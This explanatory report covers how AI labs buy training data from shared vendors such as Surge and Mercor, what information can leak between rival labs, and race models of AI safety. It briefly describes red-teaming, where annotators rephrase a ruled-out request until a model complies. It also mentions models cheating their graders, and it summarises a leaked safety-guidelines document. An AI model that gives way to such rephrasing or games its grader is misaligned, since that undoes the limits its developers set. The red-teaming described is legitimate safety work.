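# Shared human feedback vendors and information leakage between AI labs

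## How AI labs buy human feedback, and from whom

A large language model first learns to predict text by training on a huge amount of writing that people produced for other reasons. It can then continue a document but makes a poor assistant. A second phase, post-training, shapes how the model behaves and which tasks it can do. This phase needs sample answers, judgments about which of two answers is better, marking schemes and practice tasks, all of which people make specifically for training. AI labs (companies that train large models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba) buy much of this material from outside vendors. The vendors recruit people called annotators, mostly as contractors, to produce the material, and check their work.

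A handful of vendors supply most of the leading labs, and each usually works for several competing labs. This worries people for two reasons. First, a vendor learns things about each customer that a rival would like to know, and it may sell similar data to both. Second, models that learned from the same annotators, under similar instructions, might end up with the same values and mistakes. How serious either problem is depends a good deal on what the labs buy.

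### What people supply at each stage

A tax question from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a set of test assignments from one of the largest vendors, illustrates the differences. Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. US homeowners who lived in a property for at least two of the five years before the sale can exclude up to $250,000 of the gain, and both of Anna's dates qualify. A good adviser would add, without being asked, that she stops meeting the two-year condition around the end of August 2027 and could lose the exclusion if the sale slips past that month.

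The simplest thing a lab can buy is a written demonstration. An accountant writes Anna's question and the answer a good assistant would give, including the August 2027 warning, and the lab trains its model to imitate such pairs. This is called supervised fine-tuning. In *You Could Be Next*, Josh Dzieza (2026) credits ChatGPT's early fluency to thousands of people whom Scale AI and Surge AI hired to write sample replies and grade the chatbot's own. Some annotators now also write a "reasoning trace", which sets out every step toward the ideal answer in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself.

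In a preference comparison, the annotator reads two answers from the model and picks the better one instead of writing her own. If both get Anna's two dates right but only one mentions August 2027, she picks that one. At Surge she also explains her choice, according to Contrary Research, which publishes profiles of private companies. The lab uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers that no annotator has seen. The main model then learns, by trial and error, to write answers that score well. Nobody has to state the correct answer, so comparisons are quick to collect but also easy to get wrong. An annotator who knows no tax law may prefer the tidier answer. Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, has similarly complained that visitors who vote on chatbot answers at Arena, a public leaderboard, reward formatting and emojis over accuracy.

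With a rubric, the expert does have to say what a correct answer contains. A rubric is a list of criteria, often with points. For Anna, it might give one point for saying that both dates qualify, one for the $250,000 limit and three for the August 2027 deadline. In TMTPost's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？* (roughly, "Who sets, sells and marks the exams for large models?"), He Yunzhong, who leads post-training and evaluation research at Scale AI, compares the rubric to a professor's marking scheme and the grader to a teaching assistant. The assistant doesn't need to be brilliant because the professor has already written the knowledge down, so a fairly weak model can do the marking.

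Labs wanted rubrics because trial-and-error training had worked so well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Tax advice and advertising copy have no such check. To create one, AI companies together paid professionals of all kinds billions of dollars to write down what a good job looks like, according to Dzieza. Often a lab wants rubrics only for prompts its own model still fails, which annotators call "stumpers". A stumper for one lab may be useless to another. For example, in Surge's test, OpenAI's Astra missed Anna's deadline in all five attempts, while Anthropic's Opus caught it in all five.

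Annotators write red-team prompts to find a different kind of failure. The annotator plays a user who wants something the lab has ruled out, such as help falsifying Anna's moving date so that a late sale still qualifies, and rephrases the request until the model complies. The lab receives the prompts that worked and the annotator's notes on how to fix the problem.

The newest product is the reinforcement learning (RL) environment, where a model learns by trial and error. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI after interviewing 18 people in the business, describe it as a set of actions a model can take inside some software, plus tasks, each with a prompt and a grader. In a tax environment, the model gets a client's request and a folder of records and has to produce the finished return or letter. Surge's 50 tax environments hold 1,789 files, including a photograph of a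 handwritten receipt. Tax experts design the assignments, records, expected outcomes and grading criteria, and each task goes through three layers of expert review. An attempt passes if it meets 95% of the criteria, and the best model on Surge's leaderboard passed 10.8% of the time.

DAYJOB is a test, but training material has the same parts, and Barber and Denain report that labs use environments for both purposes. One startup employee estimated that requests for training environments were perhaps ten to twenty times as common as requests for benchmarks. Building an environment can take considerable human labor. In what Mercor, another large vendor, calls world-building, teams of lawyers or bankers act as a firm in their own profession and write a hundred or more emails, slide decks and forecasts. A second team then uses these documents to write tasks that the model fails. Barber and Denain's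 interviewees said that a single task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack about $300,000.

The earlier stages are not obsolete. He thinks that vendors have already collected most of the easily available rubrics for text answers, and that demand is moving to environments. Sun Yiyou, a Berkeley researcher in the same interview, thinks rubrics for expert judgment are still far from fully developed. They may not disagree much, since many environments contain rubrics.

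### From the lab to the annotator

A lab places an order when it finds something its model cannot do. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) describes a loop in which the lab runs experiments, finds the remaining gaps, and goes back to the vendor for new simulated workplaces, better graders or other experts. The lab also gives the vendor written guidelines on what counts as a good or acceptable answer.

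Labs differ in how they buy. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, often as their first customer, and sometimes advises them on building the environments. They guess that Anthropic wants many suppliers so that prices fall. They think OpenAI spends more in total but uses fewer vendors, and it processes contractors' data through an internal platform, Feather. At Google DeepMind, researchers on separate teams drive the purchases. Kourabi and Patel are industry analysts and mark much of this as belief, so it is best read as informed opinion from January 2026. Some of the labs' terms also cover annotators' pay. AFP reports that Anthropic, a Surge customer, says it requires at least $16 an hour.

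The vendor knows who the customer is. To do the job, it also needs to know the guidelines, field, volume and deadline, and for stumpers it needs a way to run the model. It does not always learn how the customer uses the product. When Barber and Denain asked the founder of an environment startup whether customers use environments for trial-and-error training or to generate sample solutions, the founder said that would be "pretty hard to answer".

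Vendors often find workers through recruiters. Dzieza describes a former journalist, given the pseudonym Katya, whose content marketing career had suffered because of AI. On LinkedIn she found a company called Crossing Hurdles, which offered copywriting jobs from $45 an hour. The link led to Mercor, where an AI interviewer called "Melvin" questioned her on camera. Such a recruiter presumably needs to know little more than the profession, the number of workers wanted and the pay rate.

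Mercor launched in 2023 as a highly automated staffing agency, and in early 2024 Scale AI, then the best-known vendor, asked it for 1,200 software engineers, according to *Who's making the most money in AI?*. Mercor now sells to the labs directly. Other vendors recruit under other names. Surge hires through a subsidiary, Data Annotation, whose website does not mention Surge. Scale built Remotasks and Outlier, and the data company Toloka has Mindrift. The Pulitzer Center collected thousands of Mindrift job postings and concluded that such companies do not promise applicants work and use the list of applicants to win contracts.

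Annotators are told the least about who the customer is. Katya's managers spoke only of "the client". Projects have code names, and annotators who work out who the customer is are not allowed to tell anyone, including colleagues. One Mercor agreement allows people to describe their work no more specifically than "providing expertise in XYZ domain to improve models for a top AI lab". Some annotators are so afraid of breaking these rules that they disguise even the code names in public forums, writing "Poe" instead of "Raven".

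Despite this secrecy, annotators sometimes learn the customer's name. An illustrator told Dzieza about a Mercor job for Meta that involved tagging Instagram videos alongside some 5,000 other people. Even annotators who never learn the name read the instructions and see what the model gets wrong. The same person may do this for several vendors in quick succession. In an essay that Longreads (2026) excerpted, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler writes that seven projects on four platforms hired and then dropped her between February and April 2026.

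### From mass labeling to expert work

Ten years ago, the typical job in this industry was drawing boxes around cars in images. According to *Who's making the most money in AI?*, Scale AI reached a valuation of nearly $14 billion with hundreds of thousands of workers worldwide. They labeled data for self-driving cars and online shops, and later for language models. Contrary Research puts typical pay at $5 an hour at vendors that rely on workers in poorer countries.

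Cheap labels could be badly wrong. In 2022 Surge rechecked a Google dataset of Reddit posts that workers in India had sorted by emotion, and judged 30% of the labels severely wrong. One example was sarcasm about cold McDonald's food labeled as love. Surge sells more expensive labels, so it had an interest in publicizing the result, but the examples are hard to dispute. As models improved, the remaining mistakes were also increasingly ones that only a specialist would notice, like the deadline in Anna's case. By August 2026 Surge's Data Annotation was advertising $25 to $50 an hour for general work and $75 to $150 for engineers, lawyers, doctors and finance specialists.

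Mass labeling continues. When Mercor ended the Instagram project, which had paid $21 an hour, it invited the same thousands of people to do identical work on a new project for $16 an hour.

### The market in late 2026

Mercor's finances are the best documented. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* draws on financial documents that its reporters saw. The documents put gross revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that first-half revenue came from makers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that labs train. Because both numbers come from financial documents, they are fairly firm. The 91% measures how much Mercor depends on the labs, but it doesn't show what share of the labs' spending goes to Mercor.

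The gross figure counts everything customers pay, before Mercor pays its annotators. Annotators receive about two-thirds of it, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, which leaves Mercor with roughly $200 million for the half-year.

Most other available figures are run rates, which scale revenue from a recent short period up to a full year. A fast-growing company's run rate is far higher than its revenue over any twelve months so far. Sacra, which estimates the finances of private companies, puts Mercor's gross run rate at $3 billion at the end of October 2026, up from $2 billion in June. The table lists the main vendors and the kind of figure available for each.

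| Vendor | Latest revenue figure | What it measures | Labs reported as customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million, first half of 2026 | Gross revenue, from documents seen by The Information | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Reflection AI, Thinking Machines Lab |
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion, 2024 | Full-year revenue, nothing newer published (Contrary Research) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral; OpenAI until 2025 |
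| Handshake | Nearly $1 billion a year, 2026 | Gross run rate for AI training, from two people who know its finances (The Information) | OpenAI (Kourabi and Patel) |
| micro1 | $500 million a year, August 2026 | Gross run rate (Contrary Research) | Not named |
| Turing | About $300 million a year | Run rate, undated (Contrary Research) | OpenAI, from 2022 |
| Scale AI | $870 million or over $1.4 billion, 2024 | Full-year revenue; Contrary Research gives the lower figure, Kourabi and Patel the higher | Meta; until 2025 also OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI |

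The two figures for Scale are too far apart to reconcile. Surge was already larger than Scale in 2024 if the lower figure is right, but not if the higher one is. The lower figure fits The Information's description of Surge as the largest data-labeling firm in 2025. Scale lost most of its lab business after Meta bought 49% of the company in June 2025, and much of that business went to Surge and Mercor.

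The vendors' customer lists overlap heavily. Anthropic and Google buy from both Mercor and Surge, and OpenAI buys from Mercor and from Invisible, a smaller vendor. Contrary Research says that most of Surge's customers also have contracts with its rivals. The overlap extends to China. Dagher cites reporting that the six largest Chinese labs together spend over $500 million a year with American data companies, and Kourabi and Patel think Surge sells to two Chinese labs, Moonshot and Z.ai. China's own vendors are still small. According to a September 2026 headline in The Information, a Chinese rival to Surge was valued at $1 billion on $30 million of orders.

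Dagher reports that "by one industry count" four US companies hold more than 75% of the market, but does not name the four, say who counted, or specify exactly what the market includes. Dagher also argues for limits on sales to China, which are easier to enforce when there are few sellers. A rough check suggests that the count is about right for expert data sold to labs. Using Mercor's June run rate, the four largest current figures (Mercor, Surge, Handshake and micro1) add up to about $4.7 billion a year. That would be more than 75% of the market if all other sellers, including Turing and Scale, took in less than about $1.6 billion. The check is rough because it mixes a 2024 total with 2026 run rates.

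The market for environments alone is more fragmented. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 startups in January 2026, nearly all with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. The large vendors have since entered this market. Contrary Research says Surge now markets environments as its biggest product, and Mercor bought one of the startups, Deeptune, in July.

Estimates of the whole market's size are much weaker. Contrary Research collects several. The lowest, from a market report, puts data labeling at $2.6 billion in 2026, which cannot include most of what labs spend, because Mercor and Handshake alone were running at $3 billion a year by the middle of 2026. The highest is $35 billion to $70 billion. It comes from assuming that half of the roughly $700 billion the five largest US cloud companies are investing in 2026 goes on computing, and that data costs 10% to 20% as much.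 The second assumption comes from the chief executive of Turing, which sells data. The 75% count and the $35 billion estimate also cannot both describe the same market, since four companies with under $5 billion between them would hold less than a seventh of it.

Mercor expects to depend less on the labs in future. It forecasts that foundation-model companies will bring in less than a third of its revenue by 2030, and AI startups and large ordinary businesses the rest. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) announces a $750 million funding round at a $20 billion valuation. In it, Mercor's chief executive says that labs and businesses draw on the same experts, evaluation methods and training infrastructure, and presents this as a selling point: "What we learn on one side makes us better on the other."

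### Why labs outsource

The labs can afford to hire their own annotators, and some do. Barber and Denain heard that more of this work had recently moved in-house, because labs wanted to avoid paying the vendor's margin and to keep their training priorities confidential. Labs still buy from vendors, mostly for practical reasons.

One founder told Barber and Denain that the vendors' main value is that "they have the guys". A large vendor can staff a project faster than a lab could recruit for it, and can shut the project down just as fast. That flexibility is a large part of what labs pay for, but it means annotators can lose work suddenly. Katya's first project was paused two days after she joined and ended within days.

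Vendors also have access to experts whom a lab would struggle to find one at a time. Handshake, which began as a job site for students, reaches 18 million students and alumni. Mercor assembled 256 professionals for one recent evaluation suite. They had an average of nearly 13 years' experience and included former McKinsey consultants and Morgan Stanley bankers. Foody claims more than five million experts in Mercor's network, but Dzieza reported in March 2026 that the company's figure for people working in a given week was around 30,000.

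Quality control may be the hardest part to replace. One environment founder told Barber and Denain that experts are fairly easy to find, but managing them and checking their work is harder. A researcher at a newer lab agreed, calling it "the grunt work". Someone has to verify the experts' credentials and check that they aren't using chatbots to answer. Surge tests applicants on sample tasks, slips hidden quizzes into the work and reviews answers by hand. Mercor has annotators install software that tracks their time to the second, but a retail expert working for the company told Dzieza that as the time allowed per task shrank, she switched the tracker off and asked ChatGPT to help write questions meant to stump the model, then had another chatbot make them sound more human.

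## What counts as a leak through a shared vendor

A shared vendor has leaked lab A's information to lab B only if B knows or holds something non-public of A's that it would not know or hold if the vendor had never worked for A. B's knowledge about A doesn't by itself show a leak, because labs also learn a lot about each other by reading one another's papers, testing one another's models and hiring one another's staff. For example, suppose B has already concluded from A's latest model that A is training on tax returns. If a vendor's salesperson then mentions A's tax project to B, the salesperson has broken a confidence, but there is no leak because B has learned nothing new.

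It counts as a leak if lab B has lab A's material, whether or not B knows the material is A's. For example, if the vendor sells B practice tasks that A originally paid for, B may never find out where they came from.

### Disclosure and inference

A sale like that is a disclosure, since a dataset passes from one lab to the other. A vendor employee who sends A's guidelines to a friend at B also makes a disclosure. In an inference, a lab works out something about a rival from its own dealings with the vendor, without receiving any of the rival's documents. For example, B asks the vendor for thirty tax accountants, hears that none are free until March, and guesses that a rival has hired them all to build tax environments. Economists who study supply chains are familiar with this second kind of leak. *Information sharing in a supply chain with horizontal competition* (2002) describes a manufacturer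 that supplies many competing retailers, some of which share private information with it. The other retailers may then infer that information from how the informed firms behave, which the paper calls the "leakage effect".

B can start training on a disclosed dataset the same day. An inference only gives B an idea of where to look, and it may be wrong, because the accountants might be working for a bank. Inferences are harder to prevent, though. A can forbid the vendor to pass on A's files and sue if it does, but no contract between A and the vendor can stop B from drawing conclusions.

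Information can get from A to B through at least five channels:

- **Ownership.** A lab that buys a vendor, or a large stake in one, may gain access to what the vendor knows about its other customers. Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI raised this worry.
- **Staff movement.** A project manager who ran A's tax project takes a job at B, or at a vendor that serves B, and remembers how A wanted the work done.
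- **Security failure.** A hacker or a careless setting exposes A's files, possibly to everyone and not just to B.
- **Reuse.** The vendor sells B the data, environments or methods it developed for A, or close variants of them.
- **Visible demand.** To fill A's order, the vendor has to advertise for tax accountants, and anyone can read the advertisement.

The vendor's interests differ a lot between reuse, a hack and visible demand. The vendor earns money from reuse, so it has a reason to do it and to call it something else. A hack loses it customers. Visible demand is mostly a side effect of doing the job, and a vendor could avoid it only by recruiting more slowly or quietly.

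### Copying and convergence

Leaks are easy to confuse with distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the outputs of a rival's model. In September 2026 OpenAI accused the Chinese lab Moonshot of doing this on a wide scale, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. Distillation can transfer a great deal of ability, but it needs no vendor because the copying lab only has to query the model. A lab can limit distillation by watching for suspicious accounts, but this doesn't stop a vendor from reselling its tasks.

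Distillation can also happen through a vendor. If Mercor's customer was not OpenAI, the retail expert who secretly asked ChatGPT to help write questions for Mercor was putting OpenAI's outputs into another company's data. That customer would be distilling ChatGPT slightly without knowing it. This wouldn't be a leak, because anyone with an account can get ChatGPT's answers, but the customer would still have good reason to be angry, having paid for human work.

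Two models can also become alike because the same people labeled for both. Suppose an accountant dislikes answers that recommend aggressive deductions, and marks them down for lab A in May and for lab B in June. Both labs' models may become more cautious about deductions. Lab B has learned nothing about lab A, since the caution came from the accountant. Labs that share labelers could therefore end up with similar models even if they stopped every leak.

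### Some hard cases

The definition is harder to apply when a vendor gets better at its job. After a year of tax work for A, it knows which accountants are reliable and which mistakes reviewers tend to miss, and B's next order benefits. Most of this is the vendor's own skill, which it could have learned from any demanding customer, and a ban on using it would stop the vendor from applying its experience. But labs sometimes advise vendors on how to build environments, as analysts believe Anthropic does. If A's researchers explained how to stop a model from cheating its grader, and the vendor then builds B's graders that way, B has a piece of A's research, which is a leak even if no one at the vendor thinks of it as one. A reasonable test is whether the vendor would have the knowledge if A had ordered the same work but explained nothing, though the vendor itself may be unable to tell.

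Management consultants have faced this ambiguity for decades. They sell "best practices" that they usually compile from what they see at their clients, with the clients' names removed. Baccara (2005) notes in *Outsourcing, Information Leakage and Consulting Firms* that clients seem to understand and accept this, even though a firm that hires consultants may be contributing to advice its competitors later buy.

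An annotator may work for both lab A and lab B in the same week. This is common and not a leak in itself. If she pastes a question she wrote for A into her work for B, that is a disclosure. The case is less clear if she only carries over a habit. Suppose she learned from A's guidelines to reward answers that volunteer a deadline the user didn't ask about, and she habitually rewards such answers for B too, though B's guidelines don't cover this. B's data now contains a trace of A's guidelines, so strictly this is a leak. But it is tiny, B could hardly exploit it deliberately, and it would matter only if thousands of annotators carried over the same habit.

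A price rise is the least blameworthy case. If A hires so many tax accountants that the going rate climbs from $90 to $140 an hour, B can tell from its next quote that somebody wants accountants. Only a handful of labs buy at that scale, so B can make a fair guess at who it is, and to that extent A has suffered a leak by inference. It counts as a leak because of where the information ended up, even though nobody did anything wrong and the higher price is useful for attracting more accountants to the work.

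### What economists have found about shared suppliers

Companies in other industries shared suppliers with their rivals before AI labs did. Research on those industries is useful partly because its predictions don't entirely match the labs' behavior.

Baccara models a whole industry of competing firms. Each decides whether to invest in a technology that cuts its costs, and whether to do a fixed task, such as accounting, itself or hire a specialist contractor. Any contractor it hires learns the technology. The contractor can then sell it to other firms at a price of its choosing, and some of it may also spill out by accident. The outcome depends on how well contractors control what they know:

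- With no control, the industry splits. Some firms invest in technology and never outsource, and the others outsource and never invest.
- With some control, contractors sell what they learn, and a single contractor ends up with all of that trade, even though many compete for the original task.
- With full control, every firm invests and outsources, and nobody sells any secrets.

In the middle result, firms crowd toward the same contractor because a firm with a secret would prefer that it not spread. A contractor with no competition charges more for the secret, so fewer rivals buy it. With full control, firms foresee that this contractor would charge them everything the technology is worth to them, so they might as well develop it themselves.

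Baccara's model resembles the labeling market in some ways. A few vendors dominate the sale of expert data, and some labs have moved sensitive work in-house. But vendors have other reasons to be large, such as their pools of experts, and the market for environments has dozens of small sellers. The technology in Baccara's model would also cut costs for any firm that obtained it, whereas questions written to stump one lab's AI may be useless to another lab. And contractors in the model can sell secrets openly, but a real vendor that did so would risk lawsuits and the loss of its other customers. The model is more useful for explaining why firms might tolerate a concentrated supplier than for predicting how much a vendor will resell.

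The closest model of leakage by inference is in Anand and Goyal (2009), *Strategic Information Management Under Leakage in a Supply Chain*. Two competitors buy from one supplier. Only one knows how strong demand will be, and its order leaks to the other. If the informed firm orders more when demand is strong, its competitor can infer the forecast from the order. The informed firm could instead order the same amount whatever the forecast, which reveals nothing about demand but leaves it with the wrong amount of stock. A later paper in the same journal, *Comment on “Strategic Information Management Under Leakage in a Supply Chain”*, found errors in the analysis of this second strategy and showed that it fails a standard test of whether the competitor's beliefs are plausible, so the theory supports the leakage problem more firmly than this way of avoiding it.

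A lab could try the same approach by ordering some tax, medical and legal data every month, whatever it is working on. This would be expensive, because the lab would be paying experts for work it doesn't need. Steady labeling orders would also hide less than steady orders for goods, because retailers in the model reveal one number, while a labeling order includes the profession, the difficulty and pages of guidelines.

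The best evidence on whether companies care about sharing a vendor with a competitor comes from investment banks, which learn a company's plans when they help it sell shares or bonds. In *Competition and the Structure of Vertical Relationships in Capital Markets*, Asker and Ljungqvist (2008) studied US deals from 1975 to 2003 and found that banks rarely had more than one client among the largest firms in an industry. One chief executive told a banker, "If you talk to my competitors, you are no longer welcome here."

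That pattern could have other causes. A bank's industry specialists may be too busy to serve two clients well, or one client may want to take over the other. To separate these causes from leaks, Asker and Ljungqvist looked at industries the government deregulated. Two electric utilities in different regions might compete for a banker's time, but until deregulation allows them into each other's markets, neither gains much from the other's secrets. Firms in these industries began to avoid banks with ties to large rivals only after deregulation. Bank mergers gave a second test. When a merger left a firm sharing its bank with a big rival, the chance that the firm switched banks rose by around thirty percentage points. Overall, a company selling shares was about 55% less likely to choose a bank that posed a leak risk. Avoiding leaks also cost money, since fees on share sales rose after deregulation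 by roughly 0.5% to 0.9% of the money raised. In the published version, they add that the wish to avoid sharing a bank substantially affects how much firms invest.

The labs don't fit this pattern. They are few, they compete directly, and most of their value is in know-how. Each of these traits went with less sharing among the banks' clients, yet OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all buy from Mercor. The labs may have less choice, since the study counted up to fifty banks competing for each deal. They may also share vendors because they can divide their orders so that no vendor sees the whole plan, which is harder to do with a share sale. Or they may think the information goes stale within months. The available evidence doesn't settle which of these matters most. Labs do seem less willing to use a vendor that a rival partly owns, since most of Scale AI's lab business left after a rival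 bought half the company.

All of this evidence measures fear of leaks. It is harder to observe whether suppliers actually pass information on, and the evidence for that comes from studies of auditors, who check companies' accounts. Aobdia's dissertation, *Sharing Suppliers and Information Spillovers*, used mergers between audit firms and the collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen as natural experiments. It found that rivals avoided sharing an auditor, especially in concentrated industries. Companies that had shared Andersen also made less similar decisions after its collapse forced them to find new auditors, which suggests that some information had been flowing between them. Kleppe (2020), *Auditor Information Spillovers and Company Operating Performance*, found evidence that companies benefited operationally when they hired an auditor a competitor had recently dismissed. Neither study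 has direct evidence of an auditor passing on a secret. An auditor who has seen how a competitor works may just give better advice, as in the earlier case of a vendor that gets better at its job.

*Client Concerns About Information Spillovers from Sharing Audit Partners*, by Kang, Lennox and Pandey, reports that rival companies avoided sharing an individual audit partner, the senior person responsible for the account, but didn't mind sharing an audit office. When companies weren't worried about leaks, sharing a partner could bring lower fees and fewer errors. If labs behave similarly, they should worry less about sharing a vendor than about sharing the project manager who reads both labs' guidelines. Separate teams would then remove much of the risk, but they wouldn't prevent reuse that the vendor's management approves.

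### Why leaks might make AI less safe

A leak reduces lab A's lead and helps lab B. Other people have less reason to mind, and might even welcome the extra competition, unless leaks change how carefully the labs work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known argument that leaks do.

Armstrong and colleagues model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, there is a disaster. Every team values a disaster at 0 and its own success at 1. The value it places on a rival's success depends on "enmity". At enmity 0 a team doesn't mind who wins,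 and at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the equilibrium, where no team would do better by changing its own safety level.

Suppose two teams at enmity 1 know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, the follower could win by choosing a little under 0.2. It would then have nearly a 20% chance of success, which it prefers to certain defeat by a hated rival. So the leader has to cut its safety to 0.3, where the follower could overtake it only by abandoning safety completely. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

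If each team knows only its own capability, it can't adjust to the gap. With capabilities between 0 and 2 and enmity 1, each sets its safety at half its capability. A leader at 1.8 then chooses 0.9, and the risk of disaster is 10%. If it discovers that its rival is at 1.7, it drops to 0.1 and the risk jumps to 90%. But if it discovers that the rival is at 0.6, it can afford complete safety and the risk falls to zero. Knowledge of a rival can therefore push either way, and the overall effect depends on how often the race is close and how much the teams dislike losing. The formulas give these average risks of disaster for two teams:

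| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Most of the safety benefit that people often attribute to ignorance when summarizing the paper comes from the first column, where teams don't even know their own strength. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation, since no one knew how hard AI would be. Labs now test their own models constantly, so a vendor leak moves them from the second column toward the third. That raises the risk by about 8 percentage points in the first row and lowers it by about 11 in the second.

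A vendor leak can also make B more capable, an effect the model leaves out, if B gets A's training tasks. When both labs know their relative positions, halving A's lead from 0.6 to 0.3 also halves A's safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rivalry between states, gives a similar reason for concern. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up, so helping it catch up removes a restraint. Shared data could also make the labs' technologies more alike. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that companies are more likely to release too early when their technologies are closely correlated. On these arguments, reusing a rival's data looks more dangerous than glimpsing its plans.

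The race model's strongest assumption is that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modeled races between states in which luck also affects the outcome. In their model, a lead of 0.1 gives the leader anything from a 52% chance of winning, when the outcome is mostly luck, to near certainty, when small leads are decisive. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge except when small leads are decisive. Labs have repeatedly overtaken each other without any of them winning for good, which suggests that luck plays a large part in their race. Someone who expects the first superintelligent system to settle everything will instead think that small leads are decisive.

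Others doubt that the labs are in a race in which each gains by going faster. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that going fast isn't clearly good even for a selfish developer. If winning may destroy the winner, news of a rival's progress is a poor reason to hurry, though labs could hurry anyway.

There is some evidence that labs react to signs of a rival's progress. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, cites OpenAI's account of starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. A mathematics problem isn't dangerous, but the race model assumes this kind of reaction. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a race in pairs. In each round, a player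 moved one step by choosing "Safe" or one and a half by choosing "Unsafe", which also raised the player's risk of a setback at the end. Players chose Unsafe more often when they had fallen behind or had just seen their opponent choose it. These results came from exploratory analysis after the preregistered predictions had failed. All players could see their opponent's moves, so the experiment can't show whether hiding them would have made people more careful.

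### The case for letting rivals see each other

A lab that wrongly believes its rival is months ahead, or has stopped testing for safety, may cut its own safety work needlessly. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, which rushed partly because the US government didn't know how far Germany had got with its own bomb. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb". *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how safety cuts spread, as each company reduces its spending on safety to avoid falling behind. If companies could check that their rivals hadn't made such cuts, they would have less reason to make their own.

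Secrecy also hinders agreements, as Armstrong and colleagues concede in a footnote. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for competitors to cooperate on safety research. A lab that hides everything also hides the safety techniques that would make its rivals' models less dangerous.

This is a good argument for openness, but vendor leaks provide very little of the openness it calls for. B learns about A, but A doesn't know what B has learned and gets no reassurance in return. The leaked information is also mostly about capabilities, such as which professions A is training on and where its model fails. B would learn little about whether A tests its models properly before release. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws lessons from role-playing games about an AI race,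 makes a similar distinction. It recommends that governments require transparency, even if only toward officials, but treats the theft of algorithmic secrets as one of the most likely triggers of a wider conflict.

Labs can also share safety information without sharing everything else. Ding models a lab that has found a dangerous capability and can warn the people who would defend against it. A rival can infer from a public warning that the lab is probably ahead. In one numerical example, the rival speeds up after 61% of public warnings. That share falls to 8% when the lab can also warn defenders confidentially, because the most advanced labs no longer have to choose between silence and publicity. Ding picked the numbers for illustration, so only the direction of the change means much.

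Some leaks through vendors would do good. Suppose lab A pays for red-team prompts that get models to help with fraud, and the vendor uses what it learned to write better ones for lab B. B's model becomes harder to misuse, and A loses almost nothing unless it hoped to advertise its model as safer. A contract that forbids all reuse would prevent this reuse too, so a lab that cares about safety across the industry might want to exempt its red-team data from the ban.

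## What a labeling contract reveals about a lab's plans

Labs publish little about how they collect human judgments. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documentation of six model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen. The labs all name roughly the same goals (helpful, harmless, truthful) but rarely explain which takes priority when they conflict. They also say little about how they choose and train annotators, how they select prompts, or which data they discard.

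A vendor needs to know most of this to do its job, though it may never learn what the lab discards. Some vendors know more because they helped make the plan. *Stellar Data*, on Surge AI's website, quotes a vice-president at an AI startup who credits Surge with helping the company decide what types of data to collect and design its tasks and guidelines. The vice-president says this cut the time needed to train new feedback models from a year to a month. Surge chose the testimonial, so the claimed speedup is advertising, but the customer had little reason to exaggerate how much of the planning came from outside the company.

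### Guidelines and rubrics

Guidelines contain the lab's decisions about tone, refusals, and political and safety limits. In the case of the user who wants help falsifying Anna's moving date, annotators would learn from the guidelines whether the best answer just refuses or also explains the lawful exclusion. A rival can discover much of this by making the same request to the public chatbot. The guidelines would also reveal the lab's reasons, its rulings on borderline cases, and any changes not yet visible in the released model.

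In July 2025, the magazine Inc. found a safety guidelines document that Surge had left publicly accessible. According to Futurism, Surge had last updated it in July 2024, and it covers medical advice, sexual content, hate speech and violence. Much of it consists of paired examples. A chatbot should refuse to write an essay claiming that gay people push an agenda on everyone else, but it may tell a joke about gay people if the joke isn't insulting. It shouldn't tell someone how to break into an office building, but it may explain in general terms how intruders avoid security and look for unsecured entrances.

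The document shows how detailed such rules can be, but it is weak evidence about any lab's plans. The reporting doesn't link the rules to a particular customer's model, and Surge told Inc. that the document was several years old and purely for internal research. The claim about its age is hard to reconcile with an update only a year earlier.

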